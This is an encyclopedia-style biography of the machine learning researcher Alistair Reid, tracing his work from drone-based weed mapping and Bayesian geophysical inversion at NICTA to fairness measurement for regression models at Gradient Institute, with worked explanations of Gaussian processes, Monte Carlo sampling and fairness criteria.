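# Alistair Reid: machine learning research from NICTA and CSIRO's Data61 to Gradient Institute

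## Reid's education, employers and colleagues

Alistair Reid is an Australian machine learning researcher and Head of Research Engineering at Gradient Institute, a nonprofit in Sydney that studies the safe and responsible use of artificial intelligence. In machine learning, programs derive their rules from data. Reid has applied it to weeds on grazing land, rock deep underground, the fairness of automated prices and payments, and, more recently, the risks that arise when AI agents interact. Several colleagues worked with him for much of that time. Their shared speciality was estimating how uncertain a prediction is, and around 2019 a number of them left government research in the natural sciences to work on the ethics of AI.

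Reid's employer's pages list his degrees and present title but give no starting date for any job, so the dates of his moves are ranges based on papers and project records. A search for his papers will also turn up work by two other engineers, Alistair Reid at Cardiff University, who works on high-voltage engineering, and Alastair Reid at Intel, who works on processor verification.

### University of Sydney

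Reid received a combined degree in engineering and science (BE/BSc) from the University of Sydney in 2007, with majors in physics and computer science and the university medal in aeronautical engineering. According to his Gradient Institute staff profile, he came to AI through an undergraduate thesis on flight control using neural networks, which are models that learn a task by adjusting many numerical weights. Such a network can learn how an aircraft responds to its controls from recorded or simulated flights, so an engineer doesn't have to write the equations.

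He stayed at the university for a PhD with the Australian Centre for Field Robotics, a research group that builds robots for work outdoors, and completed it in 2011. His thesis used machine learning to enhance imagery from unmanned aircraft. The centre's project page, *UAV Surveillance Systems for the Management of Woody Weeds*, lists a 2010 conference paper on low-cost aerial mapping for ecology, which he wrote with Mitch Bryson, Calvin Hung, Fabio Ramos and Salah Sukkarieh. *Multi-Class Classification of Vegetation in Natural Environments Using an Unmanned Aerial System* (Reid, Ramos and Sukkarieh, 2011) presents a method for telling plant types apart in drone photographs.

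Reid probably stayed at the university for at least a year after finishing his thesis. FutureBeef's *New detection and classification algorithms for mapping woody weeds from UAV data* lists him as the contact for a follow-on project that ran from 1 June 2011 to 1 July 2012. The project's final report, *New Detection and Classification Algorithms for Mapping Woody Weeds from UAV Data* (Reid, Bryson and Sukkarieh, 2012), came out that November and lists all three authors at the robotics centre.

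### NICTA and Data61

Reid's next employer was NICTA, originally National ICT Australia, a national research centre for information and communications technology. He moved there between the middle of 2012, when the weed project ended, and the publication of *Bayesian Joint Inversions for the Exploration of Earth Resources* in 2013. In that paper, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2013) presented a method for estimating the density of underground rock, which was part of NICTA's geological research at the time.

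NICTA began in 2002, after a competition under a federal innovation policy. It was a company funded mainly by the federal government, with universities and state governments as members and partners. At its peak in 2012 it had more than 700 people, about half of them graduate students. Its five research fields were machine learning, software systems, networks, computer vision and optimisation. NICTA (2015) described its work as "use-inspired basic research", and had separate business teams to find markets for the results. Geothermal energy suited this approach. Australia does not use it commercially at scale, because data on deep geology are too scarce to show where to drill. Lachlan McCalman, a machine learning researcher who became one of Reid's most frequent co-authors, led a $6.6 million federal project on the problem, according to IAPP's *Lachlan McCalman*, a biography from a professional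 body for privacy specialists.

Reid's work at NICTA went beyond geology. In June 2015 he, McCalman, Simon O'Callaghan, Daniel Steinberg and Hugh Durrant-Whyte, who had been NICTA's chief executive until the previous year, contributed a chapter on automation and employment to *Australia's future workforce*, a report from the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA). When it launched the report, CEDA said that almost 40 per cent of Australian jobs, more than five million, had a moderate to high likelihood of disappearing within ten to fifteen years (*More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years*, 2015). The figure covers only jobs that existed in 2015, not new kinds of work, so it is not a forecast of unemployment.

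NICTA itself had only weeks left. The federal government had cut $115 million over four years from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and was due to stop funding NICTA in July 2016. According to Information Age's *CSIRO NICTA merger goes ahead*, NICTA was reluctant to merge, and Durrant-Whyte had led the search for other funding until he resigned suddenly in late 2014. On 28 August 2015 two ministers announced that researchers from the two organisations would form Data61, a new CSIRO entity led by the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner (CSIRO, 2015). The ministers presented the merger as a way to strengthen Australia's digital research, but the budget had left NICTA little choice. CSIROpedia's *Computational Informatics and Digital Productivity* identifies Digital Productivity as the CSIRO unit that merged with NICTA. CSIRO brought about 350 staff and 180 affiliates such as PhD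 students, and NICTA brought another 350 staff.

There is little direct evidence of Reid's own years at Data61. Gradient Institute's profile of him mentions neither NICTA nor Data61. His name is on two publications from 2016, a paper on Bayesian computation and an account of the geothermal software, but the second describes work from NICTA's time. Some indirect evidence comes from a Data61 group called Inference Systems Engineering, which McCalman went on to lead. Steinberg, who worked in the group, writes in his CV that it did spatial prediction with "large scale demographic, environmental and natural science data". Reid's profile lists experience in geophysics and demographic forecasting, which fits that work well.

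Some descriptions of Reid call him a senior research engineer. Steinberg held that title at Data61 from 2016 to 2019, and the World Economic Forum's *Lachlan McCalman* lists McCalman with the same title there. Reid may well have held it at Data61 too, but no dated source confirms this. He is now Head of Research Engineering at Gradient Institute, and a copy of his profile there from February 2025 already lists him with that title.

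### Bayesian inference and the value of knowing what is uncertain

Most of Reid's work in these years relied on Bayesian inference, a way of using data to update a probability distribution over possible explanations. The distribution before the update is called the prior, and the distribution afterwards is called the posterior. Suppose a company is looking for granite beneath a plain, and the geology of the region suggests a prior probability of 0.2 that granite is there. A gravity survey then returns a reading that would occur 60 per cent of the time over granite and 15 per cent of the time over other rock. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for granite and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for other rock. The two products are equal, so the posterior probability of granite is one half. A method that looked only for the explanation with the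 best fit would have picked granite, because the reading is four times as likely over granite, and would not have shown that the odds were even.

Reid co-wrote *A Bayesian Inference Tool for Geophysical Joint Inversions* (Beardsmore, Durrant-Whyte and colleagues, 2016), which points out that a conventional "best fit" model of the ground may be only one of many that agree with the measurements. Bayesian inference gives each candidate model a relative probability, which shows how far the data narrow the possibilities. Someone paying for a well can then weigh its cost against the chance of success. A related NICTA and Data61 programme, summarised in SIEF's *Big Data Knowledge Discovery Project* (2019), also used uncertainty to choose the next measurement. It produced an "active sampling" tool that directs experimenters to the places where a model's predictions are least certain, and the researchers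 used it to run a laser experiment automatically. They reported better predictions from the same number of measurements or fewer.

A posterior covers only the explanations that the researchers put into the model. If the true geology is not among them, the probabilities will be misleading even though they add up to one. A poor prior can also distort the posterior when data are scarce.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because a realistic model has far more than two candidates and a computer can rarely work through them all. ML Anthology's *Reid, Alistair* lists a 2016 conference paper on this difficulty, *Extended and Unscented Kitchen Sinks*, by Edwin Bonilla, Steinberg and Reid. It is part of a line of work on variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution as close to it as possible. This is hard when the link between the unknown quantity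 and the measurement is strongly curved or has no usable derivative for an algorithm to follow. One possible use, according to Steinberg's CV, is geophysical inversion, which means working out what lies underground from measurements taken at or near the surface.

### Gradient Institute

The founding partners announced Gradient Institute on 13 December 2018 in two near-identical releases, CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and the University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018). The partners were Data61, the University of Sydney and IAG, which is Australia's largest general insurer and was the lead partner. All three helped to fund the institute, according to *Gradient Institute*, a page from MINT Lab, a research group that studies the ethics of technology. In *Safe and Responsible AI for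 Public Benefit*, the institute gives 2019 as its year of inception, probably because it was announced less than three weeks before New Year and did its first real work in 2019.

Two of the partners also provided the institute's leaders. Bill Simpson-Young, who became chief executive, had been Director of Engineering and Design at Data61 and, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young*, a member of NICTA's executive team before that. Tiberio Caetano, who became chief scientist, had spent ten years at NICTA and in 2012 co-founded a data science company, Ambiata, as a NICTA spin-off, according to University of Sydney's *Tiberio Caetano*. IAG bought Ambiata in 2014, according to Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*, so he came to the new institute through the insurer. McCalman, a third co-founder, was chief technology officer but has since left that post, according to Gradient Institute's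 *Our Team*.

Gradient Institute's original purpose was to research the ethics of AI and to build systems that behave ethically, through research, open-source tools, training and policy advocacy. At the launch, Simpson-Young gave the example of recruitment, where a system that learns from past hiring can absorb a bias against people whom an occupation has historically left out. He wanted engineers to deal with such bias when they design the system. The team came from Data61, and McCalman's biography traces his group's concern with ethics to its own government and industry projects, which included choosing whom to audit, a decision that directly affects people.

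Reid was at Gradient Institute by January 2020, when *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) listed it as the affiliation of all three authors. The institute launched publicly in December 2018, so he must have joined within about thirteen months. According to his profile, he contributed to an Australian Human Rights Commission report on algorithmic bias, and has worked on audits of high-risk AI systems and staff training for banks, sales organisations and recruiters. The institute has widened its description of itself from ethical AI to "safe and responsible AI". In 2026 it wrote the first report that the Australian AI Safety Institute published, on AI agents that interact across organisational boundaries (Gradient Institute, *Research & Publications*).

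### Colleagues

Part of the NICTA group kept publishing together at Gradient Institute. Reid, McCalman, O'Callaghan and Steinberg wrote the 2015 chapter on automation with one other author. In February 2020 the same four published a second fairness paper, *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020), with Caetano and Finnian (Finn) Lattimore. All of them listed Gradient Institute as their affiliation. The table gives the years in which each colleague published with Reid.

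| Colleague | Role | Years | Moved from NICTA or Data61 to Gradient Institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabio Ramos | Co-author on aerial imagery at Sydney; technical contact for NICTA's geothermal project | 2010–2013 | No known move |
| Simon O'Callaghan | Co-author at NICTA; now Head of Technical AI Governance at Gradient Institute | 2013–2016, 2020, 2025 | Yes |
| Lachlan McCalman | Project leader at NICTA, group leader at Data61, co-founder and former chief technology officer of Gradient Institute | 2013–2016, 2020 | Yes |
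| Daniel Steinberg | Researcher at NICTA, Senior Research Engineer at Data61, Principal Researcher at Gradient Institute | 2015–2016, 2020 | Yes |
| Finn Lattimore | Principal Researcher at Gradient Institute | 2020 | No known move |
| Tiberio Caetano | Research leader at NICTA; co-founder and Chief Scientist of Gradient Institute | 2020, 2025 | Yes, by way of Ambiata |
| Liam Carroll | AI safety researcher at Gradient Institute | 2025 | No known move |

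Steinberg left Gradient Institute in 2023 and now leads a team at CSIRO, according to CSIRO's *Dan Steinberg*. Lattimore was at Gradient Institute by December 2019, when the institute's *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) reported her research on a Bayesian way to estimate the effects of actions.

Carroll belongs to a later generation. Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, jointly funds his post at Gradient Institute. He uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how complex models learn, to develop tools for checking the safety of AI systems. Carroll, O'Callaghan and Caetano co-wrote Reid's paper on the risks of multi-agent systems, which the bibliography page *Alistair Reid* dates to August 2025.

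## Mapping weeds from the air and rock from the surface

Between 2011 and 2016, Reid co-wrote papers on inferring what is on or under the ground from measurements taken at a distance. Two concern aerial images of farmland, and the others rock up to several kilometres underground. Most rely on the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives each prediction a mean and a variance.

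### How a Gaussian process makes a prediction

A function is any rule that assigns a number to each input, such as the density of the rock at each point underground. Before using any data, the researcher chooses a covariance function, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The covariance is usually high for nearby inputs and near zero for distant ones, so smooth functions get most of the prior probability. The values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and standard algebra gives the posterior exactly.

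Suppose there are N observations in a list y, each with random noise of variance σ². Let K be the table of covariances between the observed inputs, k the list of covariances between a new input and the observed ones, v the prior variance at the new input, and I the identity matrix. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction at the new input has

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = v − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

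In a simple example, both prior variances are 1, and a single noise-free observation has a value of 1 at a point whose value has a correlation of 0.8 with the value at the new input. The mean at the new input is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. With a noisy instrument (σ² = 0.25), the same reading would move the mean only to 0.64 and leave a variance of about 0.49. Once the covariance function is fixed, the variance depends on where the measurements are taken and not on their values, so a surveyor can calculate in advance how much a proposed measurement would reduce the uncertainty.

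The covariance function has its own settings, such as the distance over which values stay similar. Researchers usually choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model as a whole. Its logarithm contains one term that rewards a close fit and another that penalises complexity, which helps prevent overfitting. Testing new settings on N data points requires inverting an N × N matrix. The computation grows with N³, so doubling the data takes about eight times as much computation.

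### Classifying trees in drone photographs

Prickly acacia and parkinsonia are introduced trees that have invaded farmland in northern Queensland. To map them, Reid and colleagues used a one-third scale model of a J3 Cub light aircraft with an autopilot, a satellite positioning receiver and a downward-pointing colour camera. It flew for about an hour along a seasonally dry riverbed, 100 metres above the ground, and each pixel in its photographs was about 4 centimetres across. Earlier large-scale vegetation maps had relied mainly on the spectrum of each pixel, including near-infrared light. The model aircraft's camera did not record near-infrared, but its photographs were sharp enough to show the texture of a tree crown.

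After the flight, the software corrects the white balance of the photographs, because the light changes while the drone is in the air, and converts the colours to a scale that separates brightness from hue. Filters then measure texture regardless of direction, since a crown seen from above has no fixed orientation. Single pixels are noisy, so a clustering algorithm groups them into segments of at least 100 pixels, each usually a small part of one crown, and the software averages the measurements over each segment.

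That leaves 24 features per segment, 3 for colour and 21 for texture. The classifier has a separate length scale for every feature and every class, so four classes would mean 96 settings to tune. A linear method therefore compresses the 24 features to four, which reduces the settings to 16.

The four classes are prickly acacia, parkinsonia, eucalypt (the only native trees left in the area) and background. Because a Gaussian process predicts a continuous quantity rather than a category, each class has its own function, with a target of +1 for training segments in that class and −1 for all others. A final step turns the four outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The software colours each segment by these probabilities, filters out isolated errors and uses the drone's navigation data to place the result on a map.

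The paper's main technical contribution is a faster way to train such a classifier. Normally each of the C classes has its own covariance function and so its own N × N matrix, and training takes O(CN³) time. The segments are the same for every class and only the targets change, so Reid and colleagues put all the classes into one matrix. Two training segments of the same class use that class's covariance function, and two segments of different classes use one that combines the length scales of both. The computer inverts this matrix once and applies the inverse to each class's targets, which reduces the training time to O(N³). To predict the output for one class, it treats the new segment as if it belonged to that class. With four classes, inversion takes about a quarter as much computation as the normal method. Training time still grows with the cube of N, so training on a very large set of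 labels would still be slow.

A person labelled 40 training segments of each class, 160 in all, with help from a ground survey of a small part of the area. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the model on nine tenths of the labels, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every label has been used for testing. The new classifier was right 88% ± 6% of the time. A standard version with a separate matrix for each class scored 87% ± 9%, and expectation propagation, a slower method that the researchers regarded as the state of the art, scored 89% ± 6%. These differences are too small to rank the three, but they suggest that the faster new classifier lost little or no accuracy.

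| True class | Called prickly acacia | Called parkinsonia | Called eucalypt | Called background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prickly acacia | 36 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Parkinsonia | 6 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Eucalypt | 0 | 0 | 39 | 1 |
| Background | 4 | 1 | 3 | 32 |

The classifier recognised the native trees well. Most of its mistakes were confusing the two weeds with each other or trees with the background. The researchers attributed much of the confusion between trees and background to shadows, which are dark like the weeds and similar in size and texture to the trees that cast them. They suggested adding height as a feature because shadows have none.

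The 88% may be too high for new land. The 32 labelled photographs did not overlap, but some labels came from different segments of the same tree crown. Cross-validation can then train the classifier on one part of a tree and test it on another, which is easier than recognising a tree for the first time. The test set also had equal numbers of each class, unlike a real landscape. Ten of the 46 segments classified as prickly acacia were something else, and the share of false alarms could be different where most of the ground is background. The researchers assessed the finished map, which covered about 1,500 by 400 metres, only by eye.

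Reid's second aerial paper, *Bayesian Fusion for Multi-Modal Aerial Images* (Reid, Ramos and Sukkarieh, 2013), uses a Gaussian process to sharpen coarse infrared images from a crewed aircraft by combining them with detailed colour photographs from a drone. The covariance function links two points strongly if they are close together and look alike in the colour photograph, so the edge of a tree in the photograph becomes an edge in the infrared estimate. In a test on 40 pairs of images that the researchers had blurred themselves, the method scored better than three alternatives on a standard index of image quality. They then sharpened real infrared images from 6 metres per pixel to 1 metre and could make out separate tree crowns. They could not measure the error in these sharpened images because no sharp infrared image of the area existed.

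### Why one set of readings fits many kinds of rock

At NICTA, Reid worked on a harder mapping task, in which the target lay under kilometres of rock. Some granites produce heat through radioactive decay, and those insulated by 3 to 5 kilometres of other rock may be hot enough to generate power. Drilling that deep is expensive, so explorers depend on geophysical inversion, which infers the structure of underground rock from surface measurements such as gravity and magnetism.

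Inversion is difficult because different arrangements of rock can produce the same measurements. A very wide, flat layer of dense rock adds the same gravitational pull at the surface whether it lies one kilometre down or four. Halving the layer's thickness and doubling its excess density also leaves the pull unchanged. Better gravity meters would not help, because the readings would be identical. A joint inversion therefore combines several kinds of measurement and keeps only the geologies that fit all of them.

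The 2013 method by Reid and colleagues used a Gaussian process to model how rock properties vary underground. A gravity reading is a weighted sum of the densities of the rock around it, and a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian, so the prediction equations still work and give a mean and a variance for the density at every point in one calculation. (The image-fusion method uses the same property, since a coarse pixel is an average of finer ones.) The researchers tested the 2013 method on gravity and drill-hole data from South Australia, and on simulations that also included magnetic data.

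This exact solution depends on two assumptions, which McCalman, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2014) described in *Distributed Bayesian Geophysical Inversions* when they replaced the method. Rock properties must vary continuously through space, which rules out complex geological structures. Each measurement must also depend linearly on those properties, which rules out seismic surveys and magnetotellurics, a technique that uses natural electromagnetic signals to map how well the ground conducts electricity. The 2013 method was also hard to divide among many computers. Reid, McCalman and O'Callaghan were equal lead contributors to the 2014 paper.

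### Sampling possible geologies

The 2014 model describes the ground as a stack of layers, and granite may have pushed into some of them. A set of control points fixes the shape of each boundary, and each layer has a rock type with its own range of properties. The team began to build a library of these ranges from laboratory tests on drill cores from the Cooper Basin in South Australia. They measured several properties of each core because, if two properties are correlated in granite, measuring one gives information about the other.

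No formula gives the posterior for such a model, so the software draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from one candidate geology, proposes a small random change, calculates what the instruments would have read over the changed geology, and compares this with the real readings. If the change makes the candidate more probable, the software accepts it. If the new candidate is only half as probable, the software accepts it half the time and otherwise keeps the current one. After enough steps, each kind of geology appears in the samples in proportion to its posterior probability. If granite appears at some spot in 70 per cent of the samples, the estimated probability of granite there is 0.7.

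An ordinary chain can get stuck. Two quite different geologies may both fit the data while everything between them fits badly, and a chain that moves in small steps will rarely cross the gap. Parallel tempering deals with this by running several coupled chains, some of which roam more freely. Scalzo, Kohn and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency and robustness in Monte Carlo sampling for 3-D geophysical inversions*, describe each chain as sampling from

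(probability of the data given the geology)^β × prior

where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 this is proportional to the posterior, and at β = 0 it is just the prior. Suppose the geologies in the gap fit the data 10,000 times worse than the one where a chain is now. At β = 0.25 the ratio shrinks to 10, because 10,000 to the power of 0.25 is 10, and the chain can cross fairly often. From time to time neighbouring chains swap positions, under a rule that keeps the long-run proportions correct, so a geology found by a free-roaming chain can reach the chain at β = 1. The chains need to communicate only when they swap, which makes it practical to run them on separate machines.

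McCalman and colleagues tested the software on synthetic data generated from known geology. In one test, they used four chains to locate granite in an imaginary version of the Cooper Basin described by 25 parameters. They ran the chains for 2,000,000 iterations, discarded the first 500,000 and kept every tenth one after that. The resulting map of granite probabilities had an area under the curve of 0.946, so a randomly chosen spot with granite would get a higher probability than a randomly chosen spot without it about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the researchers had drawn the true geology at random from the model's own prior, so the model was certain to include the right kind of answer, which is not guaranteed for real ground. The area under the curve also measures only how well the spots are ranked, not whether granite is present in 70 per cent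 of the places given a probability of 0.7.

Another synthetic test shows how a single best-fit answer can mislead. The researchers placed the basement, the old hard rock below the sediments, at a depth of 10 kilometres. An electrically conductive layer at 2.5 kilometres blocked much of the magnetotelluric signal from below. Conventional optimisation, which adjusts a model until its predictions match the data, put the basement at 3.77 kilometres. Its predictions matched the data closely, but it gave no estimate of its uncertainty. From the same data, the Bayesian method returned a wide range of possible depths, which correctly reflected how poorly the data constrained the depth. The range narrowed when the researchers added a single gravity measurement, but the conventional method did not have that measurement, so the fair comparison is with the wide range.

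### Obsidian and the Moomba gas field

The project's main product was open-source software called Obsidian, according to ARENA, the federal renewable energy agency that funded the work. The 2014 paper uses an earlier name for the software, Geothermal Data Fusion. Scalzo and colleagues cite the paper as introducing Obsidian. The notes to a later copy of NICTA's code, to which Scalzo and Kohn added files for their own study, also list the paper as the original account of the method. The notes include some of the method's simplifications, such as treating the ground surface as flat.

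Beardsmore and colleagues reported the main field result in 2016. They combined gravity, magnetic, magnetotelluric and borehole temperature data from the Moomba gas field in the Cooper Basin to map the probability of finding granite hotter than 270°C. The model covered 35 by 35 kilometres to a depth of 12 kilometres and had 101 parameters, according to Scalzo and colleagues. It ran on 160 rented processor cores.

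The map agreed well with an earlier inversion by Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency, which had produced a single model without probabilities. This is encouraging, but neither model is a direct observation of the granite, and both used seismic surveys. The Geoscience Australia model relied heavily on them, and the NICTA team used interpreted surveys to set its prior for the depths of the layers.

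Scalzo and colleagues went back to the Moomba problem with a modified version of Obsidian and left out the temperature data. They found granite of roughly the same shape as in the 2016 map, but the sampling was slow. Successive samples were so alike that a chain needed about 10,000 steps to produce one independent sample, and about a million to give reasonably precise results.

Part of the trouble was that the original software proposed changes by taking a random step of the same typical size in every direction. If the data fix one combination of parameters tightly and leave others loose, the steps must be small enough for the tight one, so the chain explores the rest very slowly. An adaptive version that learned the shape of its steps from the chain's history did worse, and one run had not converged after more than 1,000 hours of processor time. The best of the three methods, the preconditioned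 Crank–Nicolson proposal, shrinks the current parameters slightly towards the prior mean and adds a small random draw from the prior. It works well with parallel tempering because the freest chains sample from something close to the prior.

Scalzo and colleagues also tested how much the map depended on their assumptions. When they assumed less about the noise in each instrument, a bridge of granite appeared between the main body and the eastern edge of the map. When they removed what the laboratory samples had shown about rock properties, the model could still outline the granite, though with more uncertainty. But when they removed the prior information about the depths of the layers, the model could get no reliable information about granite at 3.5 kilometres from the surface measurements. Most of that prior information came from seismic surveys, which don't exist for many places that a company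 might want to explore.

Later use of the work seems to have come largely from people close to it. CSIRO Publishing's *Articles citing this paper* lists six papers that cite the 2016 article, and four of them have an author from the NICTA project or the 2019 study. The 2014 paper best documents Reid's part in Obsidian. Scalzo also thanks Reid, McCalman and O'Callaghan for discussions about the development of the original software. The citation for the modified version lists McCalman and O'Callaghan among its authors, but not Reid.

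### Reid's work at Data61

No known source names Reid as a contributor to a particular Data61 project or piece of software. He had two publications in 2016. The Moomba article describes software that the team built between 2012 and 2014, before the merger. The conference paper with Bonilla and Steinberg, listed in ML Anthology, deals with the kind of non-linear measurement that the 2013 geothermal method could not handle.

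Reid's Gradient Institute profile mentions his work on demographic forecasting and education, but gives no employer, date or client for either. He may have done the forecasting at NICTA, at Data61 or after he left Data61.

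## Measuring whether an algorithm treats groups fairly

At Gradient Institute, Reid moved from predictions about land to predictions about people. Between 2020 and 2023 he co-wrote two papers on measuring fairness and two guides for organisations that use AI. The papers deal with regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity such as a price, and compare groups defined by a protected attribute such as sex, race or age.

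### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Suppose an insurer predicts how much each customer will cost in claims and charges a premium equal to the prediction. Let S be the predicted cost (the score), Y the actual cost and A the customer's sex. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness between groups, and most are versions of three criteria.

Independence holds if the premium S is statistically independent of sex A, so men and women face the same distribution of premiums. Separation holds if S is independent of A among customers with the same eventual cost Y. Men and women who go on to cost $800 must then face the same distribution of premiums, even if one sex costs more on average. Sufficiency holds if Y is independent of A among customers with the same S, so men and women who pay an $800 premium must have the same distribution of costs.

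An insurer often cannot meet all three criteria. If men and women face the same distribution of premiums (independence), and have the same distribution of costs at each premium (sufficiency), they must have the same costs overall. Where their costs differ, the insurer cannot meet both criteria, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

For yes/no decisions, an analyst can check the criteria by counting. If a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, independence fails. The other two criteria need the same kind of count within smaller groups, such as applicants who would repay or applicants the bank approved.

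Hardly any two customers have exactly the same predicted cost, so counting doesn't work for prices. The analyst has to estimate a probability density for each group and, for separation and sufficiency, a different density at every value of another continuous quantity. Some earlier methods avoided this by comparing only averages. But two groups can pay the same average premium while one group's premiums vary much more, so more of its members pay far too much.

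### Predicting the group from the score

In January 2020, Steinberg and colleagues proposed a way round the problem, in a paper that lists Reid second of three authors. If a second program can work out a customer's sex from the premium, the premium must depend on sex. The paper therefore replaces a hard question about densities with an ordinary classification problem. For independence, Bayes' rule gives

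P(S | A=1) / P(S | A=0) = [P(A=1 | S) / P(A=0 | S)] × [P(A=0) / P(A=1)]

The left side is a ratio of two densities of a continuous score. The right side uses only the group sizes and the probability that a person with a given score belongs to each group, which a classifier can estimate. The method averages this ratio over everyone in the data, and a perfectly fair score gives an average of 1.

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of men and women. The classifier uses only the premium, and gives half the customers a 0.8 probability of being women and the other half a 0.2 probability. Because the groups are the same size, the ratio for each person equals the odds of being a woman. This is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the first half and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the second, so the average is 2.125.

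The paper's other measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing it by H[A], the initial uncertainty about the group, puts it on a scale from 0 (fair) to 1 (the score reveals everyone's group). With two equal groups, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the classifier in the example is calibrated, 80 per cent of the customers it gives a probability of 0.8 are women. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.72 bits, so the normalised mutual information is about 0.28.

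Measuring either separation or sufficiency requires two classifiers. For separation, one predicts the group from the score and the outcome, and the other predicts it from the outcome alone. If the first does better, the score contains information about the group that the outcome does not explain. For sufficiency, the second classifier uses the score alone. An auditor needs only the predictions, outcomes and protected attributes, so the method works on systems whose internal workings are secret, and even on decisions made by people.

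The researchers tried both measures on four simulations of 1,000 people each. They drew the outcomes evenly between −10 and 10, put about 70 per cent of the people in one group, and made mock predictions by adding random errors to the outcomes. The table gives the average ratio, with the normalised mutual information in brackets.

| Simulation | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
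| Same errors for both groups | 1.033 (−0.003) | 1.021 (−0.006) | 1.019 (−0.006) |
| Predictions shifted for one group | 4.489 (0.271) | 9.706 (0.890) | 6.912 (0.847) |
| Outcomes shifted for one group | 1.007 (−0.015) | 6.357 (0.841) | 10.03 (0.898) |
| Predictions more scattered for one group | 1.167 (0.082) | 1.733 (0.324) | 1.494 (0.258) |

True mutual information is never negative, so the small negative values are estimation errors. In the third simulation, the two groups have the same distribution of predictions but different outcomes, as if men and women paid similar premiums but one sex cost more to insure. Independence holds, but separation and sufficiency fail badly. (The paper lists an accuracy of 0.69 for the classifier that uses only the score and 0.50 for the one that uses only the outcome, but these figures are probably swapped, because the text describes the score classifier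 as no better than random.) The fourth simulation is unfair in a way that a comparison of averages would miss, and both measures detected it.

The researchers also used real data on violent crime in 1,994 US communities. They trained a linear model to predict the crime rate and compared its results for majority-Black communities with those for the rest. The most accurate model nearly satisfied sufficiency but failed separation and independence. Among communities with the same actual crime rate, it predicted more crime in the majority-Black ones. They then added a fairness penalty from earlier work by Richard Berk and colleagues. As they gradually increased its weight, separation and independence improved, but the predictions became less accurate and sufficiency failed.

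In this test, the average ratio for separation reached the value that indicates fairness, but the mutual information still showed a problem. The researchers found that errors affecting both groups equally could cancel out in the average. They preferred mutual information because it was more stable and easier to interpret.

Both measures depend on the second classifier, which the researchers warned must be well calibrated and flexible enough to find the patterns that distinguish the groups. If it cannot predict the group, it is hard to tell whether the score is fair or the classifier is poor. For independence, a poor classifier will on average underestimate the mutual information on new data, so a low value is weaker evidence of fairness than a high value is of unfairness.

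### Training a model to be fair

A measure of unfairness can also serve as a penalty during training. The February 2020 paper by Steinberg and colleagues, which lists Reid second of six authors, trains a regression model to minimise

prediction error + λ × (size of the model's weights) + γ × (unfairness)

A larger γ puts more weight on fairness and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. For independence, the unfairness term is the average log probability that the classifier assigns to each person's true group. The term falls as the group becomes harder to predict from the score.

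The difficulty is speed. Every adjustment to the regression model changes the scores, so the classifier needs retraining each time. A standard classifier such as logistic regression learns in many small steps, and the computer would have to repeat all of them at every step of the main training. The researchers used a least-squares classifier instead, because a single formula gives its best weights:

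Ψ = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ΦᵀT

Here Φ is a table of the classifier's inputs with one row per person, T marks each person's group with ones and zeros, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a constant that keeps the weights small. Least squares can produce negative values, so a further step makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. The matrix to invert has one row per input feature, rather than one per person as in a Gaussian process, so doubling the number of people doubles the computation. With the penalties from Berk and colleagues, which the researchers used for comparison, it takes about four times as much.

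They tested the method on the crime data and on 5,000 records of law students, where the task was to predict grades and the protected attribute was race. On the crime data, a version of the classifier that included squares and products of its inputs gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. One of the Berk penalties came close at some settings but never fully satisfied independence or separation. The linear version of the new method did badly on the crime data, because training can remove only the unfairness that the classifier can detect, but it did much better on the law school data. On that data, the new method also trained faster than logistic regression in the same role and gave equally good predictions.

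The researchers also compared the fast estimate of mutual information with near-exact values in 100 simulated cases. The fast estimate was reasonably accurate, though less so than the slowest methods. The experiments did not test the sufficiency penalty, because the ordinary linear models already satisfied that criterion. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) discussed the mutual-information method among other approaches to fair regression and proposed a simpler penalty.

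### When the choice of classifier changes the answer

The main criticism concerns the density ratio. In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) tested whether different measures of the same fairness criterion rank models in the same order. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets, covering law school grades, crime rates and medical insurance costs. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

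On independence, the ratio's rank correlations with three other measures were 0.95 to 0.97 on the law school data, 0.71 to 0.83 on the crime data and only 0.22 to 0.44 on the insurance data. On separation, its correlation with the one alternative fell from 0.86 on the law school data to −0.17 on the insurance data. These results do not show which measure is wrong. A rank correlation can also be low because the models are about equally fair, so that small errors change their order. Still, someone choosing the fairest insurance model could get a different answer with each measure, and Almajed and colleagues advised researchers to use several.

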